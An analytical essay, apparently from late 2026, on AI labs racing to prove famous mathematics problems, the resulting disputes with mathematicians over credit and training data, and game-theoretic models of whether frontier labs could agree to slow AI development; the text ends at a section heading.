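On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced ten more results. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described them as resolving, or making substantial progress on, long-standing problems. One was the existence of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can imitate it as closely as one likes. Mathematicians had wondered for more than two decades whether every group was sofic.

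A crucial step of OpenAI's proof relied on a 2019 paper by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, a mathematician in Dresden. But OpenAI had written in its announcement that there was "no progress" in the last decade. In *On the existence of non-sofic groups*, Thom (2026) describes writing to Bubeck and his colleague Mark Sellke that this framing was "intellectually dishonest". Sellke largely agreed, and OpenAI changed the text.

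For months, Thom and a colleague in Dresden had discussed these same methods, including possible extensions, with ChatGPT. Thom also asked whether those conversations had entered the model's training data, or whether the model could read them while it worked on the problem. Sellke's whole answer was, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen."

Thom let the matter rest until September, when OpenAI conceded that Buckmaster and Alpöge's de-identified data might have helped improve its models. Thom reasoned that if OpenAI could not rule this out for them, it was hard to see how Sellke could have ruled it out for him a month earlier. Sellke might have meant only that nobody had looked up the conversations, but Thom had asked separately about that and about their use in improving models, and he called the reply "materially misleading". He wanted OpenAI to disclose the relevant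 datasets and privacy settings and to explain what it meant by de-identified data. According to InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), OpenAI did not promptly respond to The Verge's request for comment.

The evidence that OpenAI's model learned from Thom's sessions is thin. Thom himself said the methods were public, so the model could have found them in the 2019 paper. He was suspicious because few specialists considered this the promising route, but a model that tries many approaches will sometimes succeed with an unfashionable one. He had turned off the use of his chats for training on June 29, but this did not cover earlier conversations, and users cannot check that the setting works.

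One of the two replies Thom received was a quick change to a sentence in OpenAI's announcement, which the company could make without giving anything up. The other was a single sentence that outsiders could not check. A checkable answer would have meant opening up records of how OpenAI trains its models, which a company guards from competitors. An agreement to slow training would need similar records.

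### Three days to post a proof

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes a rumour in September 2026 that OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science, and might announce the proof any day. On the morning of September 11, a friend texted Dor Minzer, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to ask whether he was about to settle the question. Minzer thought it was a joke, but more people messaged him, suggesting that he publish immediately if he had results of his own.

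Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002. It is about colouring the points of a network when each line between two points carries a rule. In a unique game, choosing the colour at one end of a line leaves exactly one permitted colour at the other. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours available, finding a colouring that satisfies even 1% of the rules would be NP-hard, even if some colouring satisfies 99% of them. NP-hard means at least as hard as a very large class of problems for which nobody expects a fast method.

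In April, Minzer and two doctoral students, Yumou Fei and Shuo Wang, had proved a related result about puzzles in which the colour at one end leaves four choices at the other. Even when some colouring satisfies every rule, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies even a small share of them. One consequence concerns ordinary colouring, where the only rule is that neighbours must differ. Even if three colours are enough for a network, it is NP-hard to find a valid colouring with ten colours, a million, or any other number fixed in advance.

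The mathematicians expected to spend months writing up their work, but they posted a 95-page preprint on September 14. 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, says that parts of the preprint contained little besides definitions, theorems and proofs. The mathematicians explained on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the paper was not yet in the state they would have liked. They posted a polished version on October 8.

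OpenAI did not publish until October 6, about three weeks later than the three had feared. The rumour may have been premature, since the file name of OpenAI's Unique Games paper carries the date September 23, although that could be the date of a later draft. If OpenAI had told Minzer that it would not publish that month, the three could have used the extra time to explain their argument before posting it. The company would have given away very little by saying so.

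The rush still made sense for Minzer's team. OpenAI's October papers included the Unique Games Conjecture itself and a stronger version of the team's result, with two choices in place of four. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the release, also lists a paper on the hardness of colouring three-colourable networks. By posting first, the team kept a clear claim to its work, though the draft was rough and had to be replaced within a month.

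### What mathematicians asked for

By then mathematicians had begun making collective demands. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They included Terence Tao, Peter Scholze and Hugo Duminil-Copin. According to Torres, the signatories argued that companies were using mathematics as a benchmark, and that optimising models for it "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas". They also said that rushed announcements raised serious questions of attribution and plagiarism.

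The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, based at the Institute for Advanced Study, made a more specific request. Its first advisory statement opened by saying that frontier AI companies should not test advanced mathematical problems on internal models, according to the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). Of the mathematicians' requests, this came closest to a slowdown. It would have stopped a lab from using stronger models to win priority before anyone else could use them, though it would not have limited the training of those models.

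The dispute spread to Caltech, where Anthropic and OpenAI were both sponsoring a 40-hour contest, planned for the end of October, in which teams would use AI on research-level problems. The organisers had set unusually strict disclosure rules. Teams had to publish their entire process, including failed attempts, and defend their findings to judges who assessed whether they understood them. Even so, a Caltech letter gathered 771 signatures, and OpenAI withdrew as a sponsor. OpenAI lost at most some goodwill and publicity by withdrawing, and its own research was unaffected. It also left an event whose disclosure rules were stricter than its own.

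### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, all produced by an internal model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI reported that it had fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. It had tried about 4,000 problems, so it reported a result for roughly one in 11.

About 42% of the results (some 156) came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the statements in Lean matched the original problems, which Lean cannot check. The day after publishing, OpenAI withdrew three papers, one because of a sign error and two because they relied on the faulty result, and it repaired 14 others. Together these are about 2% of the papers. Leech and colleagues considered this rate of repairs normal for frontier mathematics,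 and it does seem low for so much work released at once. But a human author or a referee would usually have caught a sign error before publication, whereas the public checked these papers after they were released.

Hardly anyone understood the proofs at first. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for as long as her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes her first impression of OpenAI's proof: "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics." The paper had a Lean certificate, so its correctness was hardly in doubt, but she could not tell why the earlier work it mentioned was relevant.

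OpenAI complied with some of the advisory group's requests more than others. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had consulted the group and drawn on its recommendations for the release. It put the papers in a public repository with procedures for corrections and citations, reported how many problems it had tried, and promised better exposition in future. It also published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues found that only these ten came with prompts. On testing, OpenAI did the opposite of what the group had asked, writing that it was "important to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics".

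That explains why observers described the same release so differently. Aaronson wrote that OpenAI had published on its advisory group's recommendation, while the Association for Human Mathematics accused OpenAI of "total disregard for the norms of scientific research". The group could have opposed the testing and still advised OpenAI on how to publish once the results existed. OpenAI followed the advice on presentation but not the advice that would have left it without the results.

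OpenAI had also held some results back for a while. On September 11, a spokesperson told the Australian broadcaster ABC that OpenAI had made "substantial progress on another Millennium Prize problem" and was working out how to share it thoughtfully. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the statement on a social network for mathematicians. This restraint was odd because OpenAI still staked a claim to priority by mentioning its progress, but it didn't name the problem, which left nobody anything to check. The statement was also likely to set off rumours like the one that reached Minzer the same day.

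The most important change since September may be the fall in cost. OpenAI said the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly priced at $100 to $1,000. On those figures, all 372 results would have cost at most about $370,000, a small fraction of the list price of the Navier-Stokes run. The real total was higher, because OpenAI also paid for thousands of failures and used a different procedure for at least one of the hardest problems. Still, a lab that hears a rumour about a rival's theorem can now try to prove it the same day for about $1,000 or less, which makes it harder to ask companies to leave such problems alone.

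On October 26, OpenAI announced three more results and a new way of publishing them. One result was a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slowly any method must solve certain logic puzzles. OpenAI had already given the results to outside experts, whom it called "shepherds", to complete the work, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*. This approach answers part of the complaint about unreadable proofs and gives the experts a role in the result. It doesn't make OpenAI wait before claiming priority, because OpenAI announces the result first and the shepherds explain it afterwards.

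### November 2026

The largest prize, the Riemann hypothesis, went to Anthropic. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from some trivial exceptions, the zeros are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both been publicly approaching a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for months. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude made significant progress on a related problem in August. In October, OpenAI's release included a proof that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none in the critical strip can have a real part below 1/8, so the proof ruled out a quarter of the strip. Previously, nobody had ruled out more than a narrowing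 sliver at the edges. On November 20, Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis.

*Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement, in which he shared the credit with the model: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis." He released millions of lines of Lean but no paper, and said that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages. Independent checks in Lean confirmed it within two days. The release was the kind of bare certificate that he and Buckmaster had wanted to avoid in August. A readable version would have taken far longer this time, and OpenAI had shown in October how close it was getting, so it is unclear whether Alpöge had changed his mind or had run out of time.

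The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided who will receive its $1 million prize or how to treat a proof that a person and a company's model found together. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news feed. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reported that in early December the institute called the proof historic but said that formal verification alone was not enough. Mathematicians must also understand the proof, and it must gain broad acceptance. The rules also require a two-year review.

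These conditions somewhat reduce the reward for speed. A lab cannot collect the prize by posting a certificate a week before its rival, and somebody will have to explain the proof, which is slow work. But the institute controls only the prize money, and newspapers and investors had credited Anthropic long before anyone could have read 250,000 pages.

On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI came closer to a tie than in any earlier contest. Anthropic released a proof that VP and VNP are different, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the late 1970s, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The conjecture compares the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas look almost identical, but there is a quick way to calculate the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent.

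Anthropic proved that, for an *n*-by-*n* grid, the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as exp(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) for some positive constant *c*. OpenAI's bound had 5/4 in place of 4/3, so Anthropic's theorem was slightly stronger, and it was also released first. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thought the techniques looked similar. A similarity like that had fed weeks of suspicion in September, but this time there seems to have been no public quarrel, perhaps because each lab had its own proof and no reason to think the other had seen it.

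It is unclear whether OpenAI already had its proof when Anthropic published, but either possibility is discouraging for anyone who wants labs to hold results back voluntarily. If OpenAI had the proof, it may have been holding it back while experts prepared an explanation, then stopped waiting within hours of Anthropic's announcement. In that case, one lab's restraint lasts only until another publishes. If OpenAI did not have the proof, its model found and checked one for a problem more than 40 years old in less than a day, which means a lab that has been beaten can catch up almost immediately.

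The next day, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that the fastest possible method for multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 steps. Its October release had already included a method that fast, and the new proof showed that none is faster. Because OpenAI had produced both the method and the proof, other labs had little claim to the result.

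In October, OpenAI also proved that Landau-Siegel zeros, hypothetical zeros of functions related to the zeta function, do not exist. Number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch, *Transformation*, described a stream of ever simpler proofs in the weeks that followed. Ben Green of Oxford obtained an elegant one by talking to OpenAI's model and said that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, got the proof down to three pages. Quanta described an emerging contest for the shortest, simplest proof "in place of the old races around priority". That may be true for mathematicians, who can no longer expect to be first, but the labs were still racing to be first later that month.

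### When the companies held back

Companies complied with requests that required only a short delay or small changes to their papers and public statements. Google DeepMind waited two days and received official marks for its answers, and OpenAI corrected its account of Thom's field and adopted rules for citing and revising its papers. OpenAI refused, or gave no full answer, when the request involved its training data or its freedom to use its strongest model. A slowdown would require a lab to give up far more than any of these requests did, so the small concessions are weak evidence of whether a lab would accept one. The refusals are somewhat more informative, because a lab that will not leave famous theorems alone for a few months has shown how much it values being first when nobody offers it anything in return for waiting.

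The people making these requests had little to offer in return. The Olympiad's organisers could provide official marking, and the companies that wanted it accepted a delay. The mathematicians could offer only their approval. In negotiations over a slowdown, each lab could offer to slow down too, which is worth much more to a rival than a mathematician's approval. None of the 2025 and 2026 contests tested an exchange like that.

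These episodes are also better evidence about OpenAI than about frontier labs in general, because OpenAI was on one side of nearly all of them, often with academics on the other. The Olympiad was the only case in which several companies faced a request to wait at the same time, and the company outside the arrangement announced first.

Contests that end in a quarrel are also much easier to find. Journalists covered Buckmaster's statement and Thom's complaint at length, while the unit distance result, where OpenAI consulted outsiders and nobody fell out, is less documented. The labs may therefore be better at holding back than they appear from the public record, though delaying a theorem is very different from slowing down training.

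## What game theory says about races for credit and agreements to slow down

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does, such as whether to slow down in exchange for a rival lab doing the same. It helps identify which facts about the labs would make an agreement hold, though it can't predict what they will do.

### Two labs that each slow or race

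Suppose two labs each decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to slow down or race. Each lab gets a payoff of *R* if both slow and *P* if both race. If only one races, that lab gets *T* (for "temptation") and the lab that slowed gets *S*.

In a prisoner's dilemma between two labs, each lab does best if it races while the other slows (*T*), second best if both slow (*R*), third best if both race (*P*), and worst if it slows while the other races (*S*). Each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, because *T* > *R* and *P* > *S*. Both labs therefore race, although both would have been better off slowing.

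In a stag hunt, a lab's payoff when both labs slow (*R*) is greater than its payoff from racing while the other slows (*T*). The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each lab does better to slow if the other slows, and to race if the other races. Both labs slowing and both labs racing are therefore equilibria, meaning neither lab would gain by changing its choice alone. Labs in a stag hunt need only assurance that their rivals will slow, while labs in a prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty for racing.

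Whether labs can agree to slow down depends largely on whether each would rather race alone or slow down together with its rival. Lab leaders' public statements don't settle this. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis said, "I think so." Dario Amodei said, "I would prefer that." These answers fit both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a lab prefers a pause by everyone to a race by everyone. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, which suggests that he expects some lab to be tempted to race while the others pause.

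*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, offers a simple way to tell the games apart. Let *W* be the value of winning the race to superintelligence with the AI under control, and let the loser lose the same amount. Let *q* be the probability that the winner loses control, and *D* the size of the loss to everyone if that happens. If nobody builds superintelligence, both sides get zero. A side that builds alone expects

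(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

This is better than zero only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who had argued on X that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, he is right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

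A bigger reward for being first raises *W*, which raises the threshold. If *W* doubles while *D* stays at nine times the original *W*, the threshold goes from 10% to about 18%. One reader of the post pointed out that the leaders of a race may have personal reasons to value winning highly, because superintelligence might save them from dying of old age.

The model probably makes a slowdown look too easy, because it compares building superintelligence with never building it, whereas a slowdown removes only part of the danger. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if one lab races and 15% if both slow, disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a lab racing alone is sure to win. Racing alone then gains the lab 0.8*W* in expected winnings, while the extra five percentage points of risk add an expected loss of 0.45*W*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, even though a 20% chance of disaster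 is twice the post's threshold. For a partial slowdown, labs need to believe that slowing greatly reduces the danger, not only that the danger is large.

### When a repeated agreement can hold

Labs decide repeatedly whether to race, so if one lab races now, its rivals may respond by racing later. That threat can sustain an agreement to slow down even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two labs agree to slow and check on each other every period. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab gives to the next period compared with this one. A lab that always keeps the agreement earns *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* and so on, which adds up to *R*/(1 − *d*). A lab that defects earns *T* for the *k* periods before its rival finds out. Both then race for good, and it earns *P* from then on. Its total is

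[*T*(1 − *d*^*k*) + *P* *d*^*k*]/(1 − *d*).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if *R* ≥ *T* − *d*^*k*(*T* − *P*), or

*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is what a lab gains in each period of undetected racing, and the bottom is what it loses per period once its rival responds. With *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the condition gives these results:

| Payoff from defecting (*T*) | Periods before detection (*k*) | Smallest *d* that sustains the agreement |
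|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.87 |

If a prize for being first raises the payoff from breaking the agreement, *T*, from 4 to 7, a lab must give twice as much weight to future payoffs for the agreement to hold. Slow detection of violations increases the required weight further.

The weight *d* depends on both patience and the chance that there will be a next period in which to punish cheating. If a period is a month and the labs think there is a 10% chance each month that someone wins the race outright, *d* can be at most 0.9. At that weight, an agreement survives a detection lag of up to ten months with *T* = 4, but only three months with *T* = 7. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), writing at OpenAI, noted in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that if AI develops very fast, the labs' choice may be more like a single game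 than a repeated one, and the incentive to cooperate falls.

How long a defection goes unnoticed probably depends on the kind of work. Carlsmith (2026) argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that research on algorithms is harder to monitor than access to computing power. A lab that defected by starting a huge training run might face questions within weeks, while one that kept looking for better training methods might go unquestioned for much longer.

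The calculation also assumes that nobody makes a mistake. If labs race permanently at the first sign of cheating, a false rumour like the one that prompted OpenAI's Navier-Stokes effort could end an agreement that everyone was keeping. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, the agreement has a 54% chance of lasting a year. Askell and colleagues mention some forgiveness as a remedy. Labs could respond to suspected cheating by racing for a few months instead of permanently. But a milder punishment deters less, so *d* would have to be higher.

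### A prize that only one lab can win, once

The condition above assumes that the temptation to defect is the same every period. This doesn't hold for famous theorems, because credit for a first proof comes within reach only at a particular time, and the loser cannot win it back by racing afterwards.

If *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *T* = 4, *k* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, defecting in an ordinary period gains a lab 1 at once and costs it 2 in every later period. Weighted by *d*, those later losses are worth 2 × 0.8/0.2 = 8 today, so the agreement holds easily. But if a theorem worth 10 comes within reach and the lab can prove it first only by defecting, the gain from defecting rises to 11, which is more than 8, and the agreement breaks. Labs can therefore keep an agreement for a year and then abandon it when one of their models gets close to a famous proof.

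If a lab would still have an even chance of proving the theorem first while keeping to the agreed pace, though, defecting wins it only half the prize. The gain is then 6, and the agreement survives. The incentive to defect therefore depends on how much a secret burst of training would improve a lab's chances. The October papers suggest that a lab can now get many results from a model it already has, which makes new training less tempting as a way to win credit. There are also fewer very famous problems left, since the labs settled several in the autumn of 2026. A lead in the AI market, by contrast, keeps earning a lab money for as long as it lasts.

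### Publishing too early out of fear

A researcher who has made a discovery still has to decide when to publish it. Suppose that another week of work would make a paper 5% more valuable, but that there is a 10% chance a rival will publish first and leave it worth nothing. The expected value of waiting is 0.9 × 1.05, or about 0.95 times the paper's present value, so the researcher should publish now. If the chance were 2%, the expected value would be about 1.03 times the present value, and the researcher should wait.

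*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models a race of this kind. Each researcher makes a breakthrough privately and decides how long to let it mature before disclosing it to establish priority. Neither knows whether the other already has a result, so fear of a rival is enough to make a researcher publish sooner, as it was for Dor Minzer's team, even if no rival is close.

The fear of being scooped also reinforces itself, because when one researcher publishes sooner, the other has more reason to hurry. Bobtcheff and colleagues prove that when two researchers are evenly matched, this race has only one equilibrium. That makes it harder to fix than a stag hunt, which has a better equilibrium that the players can reach if they trust each other. Evenly matched rivals will wait longer only if someone changes the rewards or lets them make a binding agreement.

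Bobtcheff and colleagues find that when researchers differ in ability, the one who makes discoveries faster also lets ideas mature for longer, perhaps because a slower rival is less of a threat. This suggests that an AI lab with a clear lead will be more willing than one in a near tie to spend time on explanation and checking.

Pre-emption can even lead players to race for something they expect to harm them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this situation the "suicide region", in reference to the United States and China. For example, if reaching advanced AI first is worth −1 to a country, because of the danger, and reaching it second is worth −3, each country would rather be first. Both therefore race, although both would do better if neither did.

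The paper concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That seems too strong for these numbers. If staying out is worth 0, each country would stay out as long as it was certain its rival would too. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which a pause would fail only if the countries lacked that assurance. Assurance is still difficult to provide between governments that hide their military research.

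### Cutting safety to stay ahead

Labs can also move faster by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents what is still the standard simple model of this. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

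A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and get at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. These are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's AI is 20% safe, and in an exact tie its safety is zero.

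Armstrong and colleagues compared this with cases in which teams know less. For two teams, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |

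The race is safest in every case when no team knows where it stands. Each team then has to choose one safety level for every situation, and in most of them taking risks would gain it nothing. If a team knows the race is close, it also knows that a small cut in safety could decide the result. More knowledge generally makes the race more dangerous, but in the third row, where enmity is low and skill counts for less, it is safer for everyone to know everything than for each team to know only its own strength. This is because a weak team that can't see its rival takes large risks in case the rival is weak too.

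Contests over theorems reveal how capable labs are. When OpenAI published the Navier-Stokes proof, it also alerted its rivals to the strength of its unreleased AI model. In this game-theoretic model, such information is often dangerous, as is enmity between teams. With μ = 1 and two teams that have no information about capabilities, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 50%.

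Those numbers shouldn't be taken as forecasts. In the model, each team chooses its safety level once, so no team can respond to what another does or make a deal with it. Each team's capability is also drawn at random and unaffected by its safety work, which isn't true of real labs. The model is useful for showing how a close race between enemies puts the more careful team at a disadvantage.

### What labs need to know about each other

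Askell and colleagues took a more hopeful view of openness. They were writing about labs that cooperate by investing in safety while still competing, but their reasoning applies to a slowdown too. If a lab thinks its rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

*pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* > *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*.

Labs can try to change each of these terms. Cooperation gets easier if trust (*p*) rises, if labs gain more from mutual cooperation, if a lab loses less by cooperating when its rival defects, if it gains less by defecting when its rival cooperates, or if mutual defection becomes worse. A lab can raise *p* by being open about its plans and actions. Its rival is then more likely to cooperate, which justifies more trust in return. Distrust can build up in the same way.

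Trust alone can get two labs to slow down only if they are in a stag hunt, where each lab does best when both slow. Suppose a lab gets 3 if both slow, 2 if it races while its rival slows, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows while its rival races. It should then slow if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If slowing while the rival races is worth −3 instead of 0, it needs to be more than 80% sure. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing while the rival slows is worth more than slowing together, and no amount of trust makes slowing the better choice in a single round. Better relations between OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore help in a stag hunt, but would help in a prisoner's dilemma only if the labs also expected to punish cheating.

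The disagreement with Armstrong and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two papers are about different kinds of information. A lab needs to know whether its rival is keeping to the agreed pace in order to keep an agreement, but it would want to know how close its rival is to overtaking it when deciding how much safety to give up in a race. An outside inspector could in principle report only whether a lab is keeping to the agreed pace, though any useful report on the lab's training would probably also reveal something about its strength.

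In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms, each of which suspects that the other might never stop, whatever happens. One firm can stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on an agreed date. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped helps when one firm stops first, because a willing rival will then stop sooner too. But it can undermine an agreed date, because each firm is tempted to carry on a little longer until it has seen the other stop.

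In the worked example, a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. If the average detection lag is longer than about 2.3 units of time, stopping on an agreed date can work. If the lag is shorter than about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Between those two values, the firms always race. Such low trust is enough only because the example makes disaster very likely. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if it lets each AI lab wait for proof that the others have stopped.

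### How danger changes the game

In a later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh responded directly to Amodei's call for pacing. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety advances at a constant speed *g*, less than 1. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, a disaster could end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

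The result depends on the hazard λ, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a slowdown. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, permanent racing by both is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing at least briefly even against a rival that never does. Between these values, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. If safety research speeds up so that *g* = 0.9, it runs from 0.1 to 0.2. A much smaller hazard is then enough to sustain pacing, because firms that keep level with safety give up less growth.

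If rivalry gets stronger while the hazard stays constant, so that β rises and α doesn't change, the lower limit falls and pacing becomes possible at a lower level of danger. This is because each firm's progress cancels more of the other's profit, which makes racing together worth less to both. Fierce commercial competition can therefore give firms more to gain from an agreement.

Concealment matters most in the middle range. If a firm can develop models internally before its rival learns of them, it can build a lead that the rival's response will not remove. Pacing then holds only if the delay in detection is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and *g* = 0.5, raising the hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the longest delay at which pacing still holds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a lab's internal work could shorten the delay. If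 the danger is below the lower limit, however, even immediate detection does not help, because both firms prefer racing to a joint slowdown.

### More than two labs, and unequal ones

Most of these models have two players, but at least half a dozen companies would matter to a slowdown. If a lab has five rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all five comply is only 59%.

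Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), found that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. They also found that once there are enough firms, the firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify a race among three labs. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. Each lab considers only its own share of the harm from going faster. In the main case, the labs use half their computing power on capabilities, cross the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen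 to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months to cross that stretch and face a 6% chance.

One lab acting alone achieves much less than a common rule. If it cuts its research to the level the rule would set, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. A unilateral cut therefore helps somewhat in this model, but a promise by all three labs to follow the rule would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

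The prize for being first explains between 39% and 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, depending on the order in which Gan removes the causes. These figures need some caution because Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest to match an assumption that labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the prize explains 44% of the difference on average, compared with 65% in the main case.

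In Gan's model, the prize is also commercial leadership, so credit for a theorem matters only if it helps a lab win customers, staff or investors. Settling every dispute over credit would therefore leave most of the contest in place. Gan finds that labs would slow to the common pace if each published its capability research immediately, since none could then get ahead. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematics papers had no such effect because they disclosed theorems but not the methods used to train the model that proved them.

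A gap between competitors can help or hinder a slowdown. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states, notes that a frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while a laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Askell and colleagues thought close frontrunners would find it harder to cooperate, because a small betrayal could put either of them ahead. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a tie is the simplest starting point. When one firm leads, it has to slow down while the other races to catch up, before the two can advance at a shared pace. The leader agrees to this only if safety is not too far behind.

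This means a slowdown would not affect all labs equally. A lab that is behind could refuse to sign unless it was allowed to catch up, and a lab with a clear lead would then be giving up the chance to be first. OpenAI and Anthropic published similar proofs on the same day in November, so they would have less of a lead to argue about. But they would also have more reason to watch each other closely, since a few weeks of hidden work could put one of them ahead.

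The analysis so far assumes that labs agree about the danger, but their leaders do not seem to. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of doom at 10% or more, while Sam Altman has said only that it is "not zero". Suppose disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and one lab thinks the probability of disaster is 20% while another thinks it is 2%. In the post's model, the first lab would stop if the second did, but the second would race whatever the first did. Since the first lab knows this, it would race too.

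## How much scientists lose by being second, and what haste does to their work

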